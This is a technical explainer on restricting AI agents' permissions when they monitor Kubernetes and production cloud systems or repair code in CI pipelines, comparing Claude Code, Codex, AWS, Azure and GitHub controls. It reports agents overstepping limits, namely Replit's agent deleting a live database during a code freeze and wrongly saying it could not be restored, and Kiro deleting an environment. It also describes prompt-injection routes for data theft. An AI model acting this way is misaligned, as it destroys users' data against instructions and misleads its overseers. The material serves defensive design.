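Kubernetes leaves Secrets out of its read-only `view` role to prevent changes as well as to protect privacy. The Secrets in a namespace can give access to the credentials of its service accounts, the identities that programs use. An agent that can only read could use those credentials to act as any service account in the namespace, including one allowed to delete pods, and so gain permission to write.

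The operator could instead narrow the agent's rule to `Bash(kubectl get pods *)` and deny requests for Secrets. But those rules still match only the text of a command. A role names the kinds of object and the permitted verbs, and Kubernetes checks it however the request is written. This example from the Kubernetes documentation permits reading pods and nothing else:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
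  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

A custom role that permits `get` on everything would be much riskier. It would cover Secrets, any kind of object that someone adds to the cluster later, and `nodes/proxy`, a resource through which a caller with only the `get` permission can run commands in the pods on a machine. Although the verb `get` suggests reading, Kubernetes states that `get` on this resource "is not a read-only permission" and that using it bypasses audit logging.

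The `view` role has gaps too. It excludes Secret objects but still exposes any password a developer has written directly into a pod's definition. Administrators can also add permissions for custom objects to `view`, so the role in a particular cluster may allow more than the documentation lists. An operator should print the actual role before relying on it.

Leaving out Secrets also blocks some ordinary read-only tasks. Helm, a tool that installs and updates software on Kubernetes, stores its release records as Secrets by default, so an account with only `view` can't run `helm list`, which shows what is installed. The fix in Helm's documentation is an additional role that can read Secrets. The sample role isn't limited to Helm's own records, so an agent that needed only the release history could also read every other Secret wherever the administrator applied the role.

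### What stays exposed when nothing can change

Read-only access, if it works, protects the monitored system's integrity by preventing the agent from altering its data or settings. It does not protect confidentiality, because the agent can still pass information to people who shouldn't have it. For example, an agent with read access to customer records can copy a customer's address into its answer.

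To protect confidentiality, the operator has to limit what the agent may read, which has the same difficulties as limiting what it may change. In Claude Code, a deny rule for a file blocks the built-in reading tools and recognised commands that name the file. It doesn't apply when `grep` searches the whole folder, because that command doesn't name the file. Anthropic recommends using the sandbox to apply a limit to every process. Operational data can also be more sensitive than it seems. Kubernetes warns that its metrics and some of its health checks, which are among the first things a monitoring agent would need, may expose sensitive information.

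Reads also use resources. Fielding and colleagues do not expect reasonable use of a safe method to place an unusual burden on the server, but an agent's use may not be reasonable. If the agent searches a year of orders in the live database during the checkout failure, its query competes with customers' purchases and may prolong the outage it is investigating. The MCP definition of read-only explicitly excludes the use of computing resources, so a heavy query can be accurately labeled read-only. The July specification requires servers to limit how often clients call their tools, which helps with repeated calls but doesn't prevent a single heavy query.

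An agent can also cause a change by persuading a person to make it. Suppose it reads the logs of one payment server but misses those of another, then reports that the payment company is down. An engineer who believes the report might use their own permissions to switch the shop to a backup that isn't ready, turning a partial failure into a complete one. An outsider may also be able to influence such a report, because logs often include text that customers typed. A read-only credential can't prevent this kind of harm, so someone has to check the agent's conclusion against the evidence before acting on it.

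### How read-only tools can leak data

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker controls, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and MCP's March post uses it to explain why labels on individual tools are not enough. The post describes a demonstration in which researchers put malicious text in the description of a calendar event. The agent could read the calendar and also run code on the user's computer, which gave the attack a way to send data out.

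None of the three conditions requires write access to the system that holds the data. The agent investigating the checkout might have these tools:

| Tool | Changes the shop's systems? | Private data | Outsiders' text | Outgoing channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read customer records | No | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Fetch a web page | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open a ticket | Only the ticket system | No | No | Yes, if outsiders can see tickets |

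An agent that can read logs and fetch web pages meets all three conditions, although neither tool changes anything in the shop. Someone reviewing the tools one at a time could correctly approve both as read-only and still make a leak possible. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the risk as a property of the session.

Fetching a page can send data out, because the request gives the website's server an address, and an address can contain data. Fielding and colleagues discuss this problem for web forms, which may put sensitive information into the address of a GET request. A request that only reads from a website can therefore still disclose someone's data. Searching through an outside MCP server can also disclose data, since the search terms go to that server. The July specification advises clients to show the user a tool's inputs before each call, to prevent malicious or accidental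 leaks.

Opening a file can also send data out. On Windows, looking up a file on another computer may send the user's credentials to that computer. As of late November 2026, Claude Code asks for permission before its file tools read from a path on another computer, even if an allow rule covers the tool. In `dontAsk` mode, it blocks the read.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft. For an agent that reads logs, the outgoing channel is often the easiest to remove, because the agent needs the logs, which contain both private data and outsiders' text. The operator can withhold the fetching tool, restrict it to approved sites, or block all network access except to the monitored system. If the agent also has a general-purpose shell, the network block is necessary. Software can also tighten the limits once the agent has read something untrusted.

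An agent needs only private data and an outgoing channel to leak information by accident. An agent that has read nothing malicious may paste a customer's address into a ticket because it seems relevant, and an outside contractor may then read the ticket. Even if the agent reads only trustworthy sources, the operator has to check who can see what it writes.

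## How is an agent limited when it monitors a production system?

A production system is the live system that customers use. The most cautious way to let an agent investigate one is to give it read-only commands and a read-only account. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published a design of this kind for Kubernetes in December 2025. *Architecting conversational observability for cloud applications* describes a chat assistant that engineers can ask why something is failing.

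### One investigation, step by step

The design uses two programs. A chatbot talks to the engineer and the model, and a "troubleshooting assistant" inside the Kubernetes cluster runs the commands. A separate pipeline continuously collects telemetry (the logs, events and measurements a system produces as it runs). The pipeline converts it into embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings) and stores them in a search database.

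AWS's example begins with an engineer who types, "My pod is stuck in pending state. Investigate." A pending pod is one that Kubernetes has accepted but not yet started, often because no machine has room for it. The investigation then proceeds as follows:

1. The chatbot converts the question into an embedding and retrieves stored telemetry with a similar meaning.
2. It sends the question and the telemetry to the model, which replies with a list of `kubectl` commands to run.
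3. The chatbot forwards the commands to the assistant in the cluster.
4. The assistant runs commands from an allowlist of read-only operations, using a service account with read-only permissions, and returns the output.
5. The model decides whether to request more commands or to answer.
6. Once it has enough information, the chatbot sends it the question, the telemetry and all the results, and passes its final answer to the engineer.

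Suppose the online shop's pending pod is called `checkout-7`. The model might first request `kubectl get pods` and `kubectl describe pod checkout-7`. The second command prints recent events, which may show that none of the cluster's three machines has enough free memory. The model could then recommend adding a machine or lowering the memory the pod requests. The pod would have no logs to check, because its program never started.

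The model might instead propose `kubectl delete pod checkout-7`, since the replacement pod might start normally. The assistant would reject the command because it isn't on the permitted list. Even if someone had added it by mistake, Kubernetes would reject it because the account can't delete pods.

### Why the design limits both the commands and the account

The account's permissions can block commands that pattern matching allows by mistake, and the command list covers operations that those permissions don't affect. For example, `kubectl config` can change the settings file on the computer where it runs. The cluster receives no request, so only the command list can block this change.

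The agent's command list also helps when someone expands the service account's permissions. An administrator might later let the account restart pods because another program uses it too. The agent still can't restart anything until someone also changes its command list.

A second limit helps less if one person writes both from the same mistaken assumption. An administrator who believes that `get` is always harmless may allow it for every kind of object, including Secrets, in both limits. AWS recommends an account that can view only pods, services, events and logs, and only within specific namespaces.

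Restricting the agent to certain namespaces mainly protects confidentiality. A cluster may run the payroll system alongside the shop, and an agent investigating the checkout doesn't need payroll logs. Without the restriction, any engineer who asked the chatbot about payroll could still see those logs, even if the agent's account were read-only.

AWS also recommends removing sensitive information from application logs before the pipeline creates the embeddings. The telemetry in step 1 comes from the search database, so neither the command list nor the service account controls what the model receives from it. If the pipeline stores a log entry with a customer's address, any later question similar in meaning to that entry may retrieve it. A namespace limit on the service account doesn't limit the search either, so if the pipeline collects logs from the whole cluster, the operator has to separate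 the stored records as well.

Even if the pipeline removes sensitive data from the stored logs, the agent can still see that data by requesting a pod's current logs with `kubectl logs`, because those haven't passed through the pipeline. To prevent this, developers have to keep sensitive data out of the logs in the first place. As of June 2026, AWS's commercial operations agent, AWS DevOps Agent, did not filter personal information from its summaries, and AWS similarly recommended redacting such data before storing it in logs.

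### OpenAI's rule for the same commands

The rules that OpenAI (2026) published in May for its own use of Codex include one for Kubernetes:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe", "logs"]],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging.",
)
```

These are much the same commands as an investigator in AWS's design would need, but an `allow` rule in Codex only exempts them from the usual limits. A command the rule doesn't cover, such as `kubectl delete`, stays inside the sandbox and needs approval to reach a cluster that OpenAI's network policy doesn't list, whereas AWS's assistant refuses to run it.

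The rule also does not limit the kind of object, the namespace or the cluster, so it matches requests for Secrets, as the earlier Claude Code rule for `kubectl get` does. An engineer's computer often has access to several clusters, and an option at the end of the command can select any of them. If the engineer's account can read passwords in production, the agent can read them too, without a permission prompt.

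This may be a reasonable choice for an engineer who is present and could run the same commands by hand. Applying the same rule to an agent that answers questions from a whole company would be riskier, because people could use the agent to get information that they can't access from their own accounts.

### What a read-only investigator can't find or do

An agent using AWS's recommended account may not even be able to find out why a pod is pending. If `checkout-7` is waiting for disk space, the event will mention its storage request, which Kubernetes keeps as a separate object called a PersistentVolumeClaim. The agent can't open the claim to see what went wrong, because the account only lets it view pods, services, events and logs.

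The agent has a similar problem with a memory shortage. The machines in a cluster, called nodes, don't belong to any namespace, so permissions that apply within the shop's namespace don't cover them. The pods using up the memory may also belong to another team. The agent can report that the cluster has run out of memory, but it can't tell who is using it, because the namespace limit that protects the other team's data also blocks the agent from checking.

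A read-only agent also can't answer questions that require changing the system. Engineers often test an explanation by restarting a program, turning on more detailed logging, running a command inside a container or making a test purchase. The agent has to work from what the system has already recorded.

Reading a system's records can be enough to find a likely cause. AWS's *AI-powered event response for Amazon EKS* describes a February 2026 demonstration in which AWS DevOps Agent investigated a processor spike in a test cluster. The cluster's records showed that the component that automatically adds capacity had not done so because it had failed 472 times in about two hours to read the measurement it relied on. But to confirm that this was the whole explanation, someone would have to repair the measurement and check whether the next spike passed without trouble.

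The agent also can't end the outage, so if it finds the cause at 3 a.m. and nobody is awake to fix it, customers still can't check out.

### Adding an operation

When an investigation fails for lack of permission, the team first has to find out which limit refused the call. A refusal by the agent's own software means that the command list lacks an entry, and a "forbidden" error from Kubernetes means that the account lacks a permission. A new operation often needs both. To let the agent examine storage requests, the team would allow `kubectl get pvc`, the short name for these objects, and add the following to the account's role:

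```yaml
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["persistentvolumeclaims"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
```

This adds one kind of object and two ways of reading it. Switching the account to Kubernetes' general `view` role would also solve the problem, but it would expose most other objects in the namespace. AWS likewise advises customers of its DevOps Agent to include only the services their applications use and to name specific actions instead of using wildcards.

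AWS also limits what those customers can add. According to AWS's *What's new*, since August 5, 2026 a customer can extend the agent's investigation role with any action in AWS's standard read-only policy, plus three others that start a database query, stop a query, and decrypt data. Starting a query makes the database do work, and decryption can reveal a lot even though it changes nothing, so AWS had to go beyond what its own policy counts as reading. If a customer gives the role broader permissions, the agent's internal controls still restrict what it does.

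### What a log of refused calls reveals

A log of refusals tells the team which permissions the agent tried to use and didn't have. OpenAI records Codex's approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests, and uses them to find out how often the sandbox interrupts work and where the settings need adjusting. For the checkout investigator, a month's log might contain these entries:

| Refused call | Count | Likely explanation | Response |
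|---|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pvc` | 14 | The task needs a permission that the agent lacks | Add it to the list and the role |
| `kubectl -n shop get pods` | 30 | A permitted command with an option before `get` | Adjust the pattern, or tell the model which form to use |
| `kubectl delete pod checkout-7` | 2 | The model tried a repair, or followed someone else's instructions | Read the session and keep the refusal |
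| `kubectl get secrets` | 1 | Unclear | Read the session |

The counts in the table are a poor guide to importance, because the most frequent refusal is a matter of wording and the single request for secrets may deserve the most attention. The command alone also doesn't explain why the agent made the request. When a security alert involves Codex, OpenAI has a second agent examine the user's original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions. That agent passes its analysis to the security team, which has to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs a response.

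A refusal log may not show every permission the agent needs but lacks. If the prompt lists the permitted commands, the model may never try any others, and the only sign of a gap will be a vague answer. The log also can't show excess permissions, because the software doesn't refuse permitted calls. To find those, the team has to compare the allowlist with a log of successful calls and look for entries the agent never uses. An unused entry may still be needed in a rare kind of outage.

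The agent must not be able to edit the records of its own actions. AWS DevOps Agent keeps a journal of its reasoning steps and actions, and AWS states that the agent can't change an entry after recording it. An injected instruction could still cause a bad action, but it couldn't make the agent erase the record of it.

### From diagnosis to repair in AWS's agent

Until August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent could investigate a problem and recommend a repair, but couldn't make it. As of June, AWS stated that the agent's tools could not change a customer's resources, except to open tickets and support cases, and listed this limit among its protections against prompt injection. On August 25, AWS added "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are on by default, while any that create or modify something are off.

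An engineer who writes under the name Takayama tested the feature three days later. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) explains that a customer has to register a role for changes and then turn the feature on. After that, a person has to approve every change.

Takayama quotes AWS's guide on how the limits combine. Let R be the operations that the role permits, L the list of operations that AWS supports for this purpose, P the operation that the person has approved, and G a set of operations that AWS always refuses. The agent can then perform only

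(R ∩ L ∩ P) − G,

which means operations that are in R, L and P but not in G. AWS puts this into effect by issuing a temporary credential for each approved action, limited to that operation and the resources it concerns. AWS also links each approval to one specific paused tool call, so the software can match a person's answer to the request that prompted it.

The set R can be surprisingly large. The ready-made policy in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) permits every action on every resource, except the actions of nine services that mostly manage identities and accounts. It still permits eight actions from those services, most of them informational. Because the policy is a denylist, it will also permit the agent's role to make changes in any new service that AWS launches. The protection comes from L, an allowlist, and from the approval. A customer can also replace the ready-made policy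 with a narrower one.

Takayama tried two repairs on a demonstration system. The table adds a deletion, which Takayama didn't try but AWS's guide covers.

| Proposed repair | In the role (R)? | On AWS's list (L)? | Always refused (G)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a firewall rule so that a server can reach its database | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Restore a missing network route | Yes | Yes | No | Ran after approval, and the service recovered |
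| Delete a server | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes | Refused, even with approval |

The agent refuses deletions because AWS thinks people should delete things themselves, with their own credentials. It also refuses to change the boundaries that limit permissions. It won't pass a role to another service either, because that service might then do something the agent can't.

By early December 2026, AWS had renamed the product AWS Ops Agent and expanded the repairs it could make. The customer defines which actions the agent may take and approves them before they run. The agent checks that each action is safe before applying it and confirms afterwards that the problem is gone. An entry for December 2 in AWS's *Document history* describes plans that run one stage at a time, with ways to stop a plan and roll back its changes.

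A customer who turns on repairs gives up one of the protections AWS described in June. Manipulated telemetry that misleads the agent's diagnosis can then also affect the repair the agent proposes, so the person approving the repair can't judge it by the command alone.

### Judging diagnosis and repair separately

In Takayama's first test, the agent investigated the fault and produced a plan, but the plan included an operation that the agent wasn't allowed to perform. If only completed repairs counted, this test would be a failure, even though the plan was usable. Restarting a service, on the other hand, may end an outage without anyone learning what caused it. A team deciding whether to give an agent write access therefore needs to measure separately how often its diagnosis is right and how often its repair works without causing further damage.

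On AWS's product page, Western Governors University reports resolving one disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, reports an investigation that took 20 to 30 minutes instead of one to two hours. The agent traced Zenchef's fault to a recent code change, and the team gave the findings to the engineer responsible. In both cases, the agent's reported contribution was to find the cause. AWS chose both examples, and neither includes a count of investigations that went wrong. They suggest that a read-only agent can save time, but they offer no reason to let it make repairs.

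### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's equivalent is Azure SRE Agent. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Microsoft treats whether the agent must ask before acting separately from what it can access. As of late 2026, Microsoft describes two main run modes. In Review mode the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it acts without asking. *Run Modes*, a page on an independent demonstration site, lists Review as the default. Microsoft also mentions a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor. It advises customers to start in Review and move to Autonomous once they are confident in how the agent handles a type of problem.

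What the agent can reach depends on its own identity in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. When customers create an agent, they choose one of two permission levels, which Microsoft calls Reader and Privileged. The two choices combine as follows:

| | Reader | Privileged |
|---|---|---|
| **Review** | Investigates and proposes; a repair needs approval and an administrator's permissions | Investigates and proposes; repairs after an administrator approves |
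| **Autonomous** | Investigates; asks an administrator to authorise any repair | Investigates and repairs without asking |

Only the last combination lets the agent change production without anyone involved. An agent in "Autonomous" mode may still be unable to make repairs, and the identity of an agent in "Review" mode may still have write access. Microsoft lets customers set the mode separately for each incident plan and scheduled task, so the same agent might restart a test server by itself but need approval before changing the checkout.

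Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* gives a worked example in which an agent drafts a plan to correct a faulty setting but can't apply it until a manager with the Administrator role has reviewed and approved it. If the agent has only Reader permissions, it can ask the administrator to authorise the action with the administrator's own credentials. Microsoft states that the agent doesn't keep the administrator's permissions and returns to its own identity when the operation is complete.

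AWS and Microsoft both grant temporary permission for a repair, but they differ in what they let the agent propose. AWS maintains a list of supported changes, while Microsoft's agent can run any action available through Azure's command-line program. The main limits on Microsoft's agent are therefore its permissions and the approval step, though customers can add approval policies for individual tools. Microsoft's approach would not have ruled out the firewall repair in Takayama's test as an unsupported change, but it leaves more for the administrator to judge because the agent can propose almost any action.

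Both companies keep permissions and approval separate when an agent works outside their own clouds. For example, when a customer connects Azure SRE Agent to Google Cloud, the connection starts with read access. Microsoft notes that switching it to write access doesn't give the agent new permissions in Google Cloud, so an administrator there has to grant those too.

An agent can also diagnose a problem and leave the repair to others. AWS describes passing the diagnosis to a coding agent, which changes the code in a repository instead of the running system.

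### When agents with write access caused damage

Two incidents from 2025 show that the credentials an agent is given can matter more than its instructions. In the first, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported in July that Replit's agent, which builds and hosts applications, had deleted the live database of an application he was building. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to alter the software. After the deletion, the agent told him it couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

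Replit's agent made the deletion using its ordinary permission to change the application's database. The code freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, whereas a read-only credential for the live database would have stopped the deletion. But an agent that builds an application has to change some database as it works. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent can then have write access to the development database and read-only access, or none, to the production database.

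The second incident happened inside Amazon in December 2025. The Financial Times reported the following February that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make changes to a system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate its environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputed this account of the cause and blamed user error. It said an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of its two regions in mainland China.

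On either account, the agent used permissions from the engineer's role. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletion, but also the work the engineers wanted done. A role that permitted changes but not deletion would have suited the job better. Amazon said it afterwards required a second person to review access to production.

AWS later built a ban on deletions into its operations agent. The ban would have covered both incidents if it had applied to the agents involved, but it wouldn't cover a harmful change that deletes nothing, such as a new network route that misdirects customers' traffic. For changes like that, the operator has to rely on the person who approves them and on being able to roll them back.

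## How is an agent limited in a CI pipeline?

A continuous integration (CI) pipeline is a set of automated jobs that build and test a project whenever someone changes its code. An agent in a pipeline usually has to change the code, so it needs to edit files, install packages and run programs, whereas an agent that monitors production can do useful work just by reading. The pipeline agent works on a copy of the code, so a bad edit does little harm until someone accepts it into the project. Most of the risk comes from what the agent's programs can reach while they run, such as passwords, the network and the shared repository.

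OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* (as of late May 2026) gives a sample pipeline in which Codex repairs failing tests. It runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and starts when the ordinary tests fail:

1. The pipeline fetches the failing version of the code.
2. It installs the packages that the project depends on.
3. Codex runs the tests, looks for the smallest change that makes them pass, and edits the files.
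4. The pipeline runs the tests again.
5. If they pass, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that people can review before it joins the project.

A read-only agent could suggest a cause for a pipeline failure but couldn't test a fix. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains how GitHub secures agents in its own pipelines, notes that coding work needs broad access to compilers, interpreters, scripts and the repository. On a public project, an agent with this access may also read issues and pull requests that anyone can submit.

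### What permission to run the tests allows

In a JavaScript project, the file `package.json` defines what `npm test` does. The online shop's file might contain this:

```json
{ "scripts": { "test": "node test/run.js" } }
```

As with `npm run test`, an agent that can edit this file can change what the command does while the allow rule still matches. It can do the same by editing the test programs or the shop's code, which the tests run.

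An agent with permission to edit code and run its tests can run any program that the machine allows, even if the operator stops it from editing `package.json` and the tests. The agent has to edit the shop's code to repair it, and the tests have to run that code to check the repair.

Running the model's code can cause damage even without an attacker. The model might write a clean-up function that deletes the wrong folder, and the tests would call it. Installing packages adds more unknown code, because many package managers can run scripts that come with a package.

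In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model reviews actions. As of late November 2026, this mode drops allow rules that grant arbitrary code execution, including rules for every shell command, any Python program, and package managers' `run` commands. It keeps narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)`. A narrow rule prevents the agent from starting the project's other scripts, such as one that publishes a release, but it doesn't limit what the test script contains.

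Other rules don't apply inside the test program either. According to Anthropic, a deny rule for a file doesn't stop a script from opening that file itself, so a test can read a password file even if the operator has denied access to it. A test can also contact a server despite a deny rule, because the permission check covered only the command `npm test`.

### The machine, the token and the network

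The list can't limit what a test program does, so the operator has to limit the machine that runs it. If the machine is disposable, any damage to its files disappears when the job ends. If its access token can only read the repository, the program can't use that token to change the project. If the network allows only a few addresses, the program has few places to send data.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's product for running agents in pipelines, is designed to limit what an agent can access. In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, every program on the machine has the same level of trust, so any of them may be able to read credentials from environment variables and settings files. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container behind a firewall. To keep the language model key and the credentials for outside tools out of that container, GitHub stores them in two others. The container with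 the key forwards the agent's requests to the model.

Running the agent in a container makes building software harder, because the compilers and packages are on the machine outside it. Installing them again inside would duplicate the setup and require more openings in the firewall. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files, so it can use the installed compilers but can't alter them. GitHub also hides selected paths by placing empty folders over them.

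OpenAI's sample pipeline has fewer of these protections. It gives the whole workflow permission to write to the repository and makes the OpenAI key available to every step of the job. The Codex sandbox limits the commands that the agent runs in step 3, but step 4 runs the tests outside the sandbox, on code that Codex has just edited. If that code does something harmful, the job still has the key and permission to write.

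OpenAI calls the sample minimal and advises operators to give a workflow only the permissions it needs. In GitHub Actions, each job can have its own permissions, so a team adapting the sample could open the pull request from a second job and leave the first with only read access.

### When nobody can answer a prompt

A CI pipeline may have no one at the keyboard to approve a call that isn't on the permitted list, so the software must allow or reject the call automatically, or wait for an answer that may never come.

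Claude Code runs without a conversation when the operator starts it with `claude -p`. As of late November 2026, Anthropic says that such a run starts in Manual mode unless the operator chooses another mode, and that it denies any call that needs approval. An allow rule, a hook, or a program that the operator supplies to answer prompts can still approve the call.

Pre-approval therefore has a stronger effect in a pipeline, where an unlisted call is refused instead of prompting the developer as it would on a laptop. This makes the allow list behave much more like a true allowlist, though the exceptions for recognised reads still apply.

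Anthropic recommends `dontAsk` mode for pipelines in which the operator defines in advance what the agent may do. The mode refuses any action that would otherwise cause a permission prompt, and it also blocks the tool Claude uses to ask the user questions. Setting the mode explicitly also protects against changes in the default. Before version 2.1.302, some unattended runs that specified no mode could start in auto mode, where the reviewer model could approve a call that Manual mode would have refused.

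Some companies connect Claude Code to their own program, which answers its permission prompts. If nobody is on duty, the run waits for that program. The option `--permission-prompts none` removes the wait. According to Anthropic (as of September 2026), Claude Code then denies any call that would have caused a prompt, unless a hook allows it, and tells the model that nobody can approve the call and that it shouldn't try again.

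The run continues after a refusal, so Claude may write a weaker repair without a package it needs. A pipeline that checks only whether the program ended without an error would then report success. Claude Code can list the refused calls in its final output, so the operator can make the job fail or alert someone if that list isn't empty.

A missing tool can go unnoticed in the same way. If the settings for an MCP server are invalid, Claude Code skips the server, and the run still exits cleanly unless the pipeline checks for the error. Codex lets the operator mark a server as required, so the run stops with an error if that server doesn't start.

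An allowlist may also have no effect in the pipeline's mode, as with Claude Code's `bypassPermissions`. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) records that one automatic mode of Google's Gemini CLI agent ignored fine-grained tool allowlists until version 0.39.1, released by April 2026. A team can check its setup by having the agent request a harmless unlisted command, in the same mode and version as the pipeline, and confirming that the software refuses it.

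### Codex's defaults

Codex relies more on its sandbox than on a list of permitted actions. A run started with `codex exec` is read-only by default. OpenAI's *Command line options* recommends the approval policy `never` for unattended runs, so that Codex doesn't pause for permission. OpenAI describes the read-only sandbox combined with `never` as a CI setting in which Codex can only read files. The operator has to choose the `workspace-write` sandbox to let Codex repair code.

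The two products then treat unlisted commands differently. The table assumes that no rule matches any of the three commands.

| Unlisted command | Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode | Codex with `workspace-write` and `never` |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir reports` | Refuses | Runs |
| `npm test` | Refuses | Runs inside the sandbox |
| A download from an outside site | Refuses before it starts | Starts, but can't reach the network by default |

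Claude Code's approach gives the operator a short list to review and a clear record of what the agent tried. Codex's approach suits test runners better, because the sandbox also limits the programs that a command starts. The operator of a Codex pipeline should usually not write an `allow` rule for `npm test`, because the tests can run without one and the rule would take them out of the sandbox.

An operator can combine a list of permitted actions with a sandbox. In Claude Code, however, sandboxed shell commands run without prompting by default, so `dontAsk` mode, which turns prompts into refusals, would not block commands missing from the list. An operator who wants both limits has to switch off that automatic approval.

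### GitHub's staged writes, step by step

An agent may finish a repair and still need to change something outside its machine, for example by opening a pull request. GitHub Agentic Workflows handles this with staged writes, in which the agent proposes a change as data and a separate job checks it and carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated October 1, sets out the procedure in detail. Together with GitHub's other descriptions, it gives this sequence:

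1. The workflow's author lists the kinds of change that the agent may propose. A compiler turns the workflow into separate jobs and assigns permissions to each.
2. The agent runs in a job whose token can only read. It looks at code, issues and pull requests through a read-only connection to GitHub.
3. To propose a change, the agent calls a tool such as `create_pull_request`. The tool doesn't contact GitHub. It checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file as one line of data.
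4. After the agent exits, GitHub Actions stores the file, and a second job downloads it.
5. The second job checks the type, number and content of the proposed changes.
6. It uses its own write permission to perform the changes that pass.

The specification writes the central requirement as a formula. For every workflow,

permissions(agent) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅,

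which means that the agent's job has no permission to write. The credentials for the second job must also stay out of the agent's reach for as long as the agent runs. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore gains the ability to propose changes, but would have to break into the second job to make any others. That job should have only the permissions its operations require. If it only creates issues, for example, it doesn't need permission to open pull requests.

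A cap on numbers limits how often an agent can perform an operation, which a list of permitted operations can't do. GitHub gives the example of an agent that may create at most three pull requests in a run. If a malicious comment persuades the agent to propose fifty, the maintainers will have no more than three to close. As of late November 2026, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives a default maximum of one pull request, one issue and one comment per run, which the workflow's author can raise.

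Suppose the shop's developers want an agent to repair tests and comment on the issue that started the run. They could write:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    title-prefix: "[ai] "
    max: 3
    protected-files: fallback-to-issue
  add-comment:
```

The second job would then treat the agent's proposals as follows:

| Proposed change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a pull request that corrects the tax calculation | Performed | It passes every check. |
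| Close an old issue | Not performed | The author didn't enable this type. |
| Open a fourth pull request | Not performed | The cap is three. |
| Comment with a link to an unapproved site | Posted without the link | The content filter removes it. |
| Comment on an unrelated issue | Not posted there | By default, comments go only to the item that started the run. |
| Open a pull request that changes a protected file | Becomes an issue for people to review | The author chose this fallback. |
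| Open a pull request with a plausible but wrong repair | Performed | None of the checks judges whether code is correct. |

The author can restrict other operations in similar detail. The author can let a reviewing agent comment on a pull request but not approve it, and can limit an agent that sorts issues to certain labels, which matters because some projects use labels to start other workflows. When the agent attaches a text file to an issue, software on the read-only side reads the file and passes its contents to the privileged job. The privileged job never opens a path that the agent chose, so the agent can't use that job to read files that only the job can reach.

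Every workflow also includes a tool for reporting missing tools. Such a report can reveal a gap that doesn't appear in a log of refusals, but only if the model detects the gap.

With staging, the agent receives an identifier confirming that the software recorded its proposed change, but it can't learn during the run whether GitHub accepted the change. It therefore can't correct a pull request that fails to open. If several changes depend on one another and a later one fails, the second job doesn't undo those it has already made.

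The specification acknowledges that the agent could still stay within every limit and produce content that looks legitimate but is wrong for its context, as in the last row of the table. The usual protection is a person who reads the pull request, but the author can remove that protection too, by allowing an experimental output that merges pull requests once they meet certain conditions.

### Who controls the list

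A project's repository often contains the agent's settings as well as the project's code. A stranger can propose changes to both in one pull request, and a pipeline that tests the pull request may load the changed settings along with the changed code.

For this reason, Claude Code treats rules that grant permission differently from rules that take it away. On a developer's computer, it applies a project's allow rules only after the developer has accepted a dialog saying that they trust the folder. It applies the project's deny and ask rules in any case, since these can only restrict the agent. But `claude -p` never shows the dialog, so a pipeline on a new machine gets a mixture:

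| Setting | Effect in a `claude -p` run on an untrusted folder |
|---|---|
| Administrator's rules | Apply, and the project can't override them |
| Project's deny and ask rules | Apply |
| Project's allow rules | Claude Code skips them with a warning |
| Project's hooks | Run |
| Project's MCP servers | Connect |

The last two rows describe behavior that an operator would miss by studying only the permission rules. Claude Code ignores the project's allow rules, which would only remove prompts. But Anthropic states that Claude Code runs the project's hooks, which are programs, even in a folder that nobody has trusted.

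Anthropic offers several ways to limit what Claude Code loads from a project. The option `--bare` skips the project's hooks, MCP servers and written instructions, but still applies environment variables and some helper programs from the project's settings. Anthropic plans to make it the default for `claude -p`. With `--setting-sources user`, Claude Code doesn't read the project's settings files. An operator can also switch off hooks for a single run, but has to do so on the command line, because the project's settings take precedence over the operator's personal settings and can switch the hooks back on.

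The permission mode needs similar care because a project's settings can select one that accepts file edits automatically. The settings can select any other mode except auto and `bypassPermissions`. A mode given on the command line overrides the project's settings.

An administrator can also make the centrally managed rules the only ones that apply. Neither the project nor a developer who edits the pipeline's command can then add permissions. The project can't add restrictions either, which might matter if its maintainers know of a dangerous script that the administrator doesn't. Because pipeline machines are temporary, the administrator has to install the managed settings on each new one.

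Codex's `--ignore-rules` option skips the user's and project's rule files. This prevents a pull request from adding an `allow` rule that lets a command run outside the sandbox. The option also ignores any `forbidden` rules in those files, so the sandbox has to provide the protection they gave.

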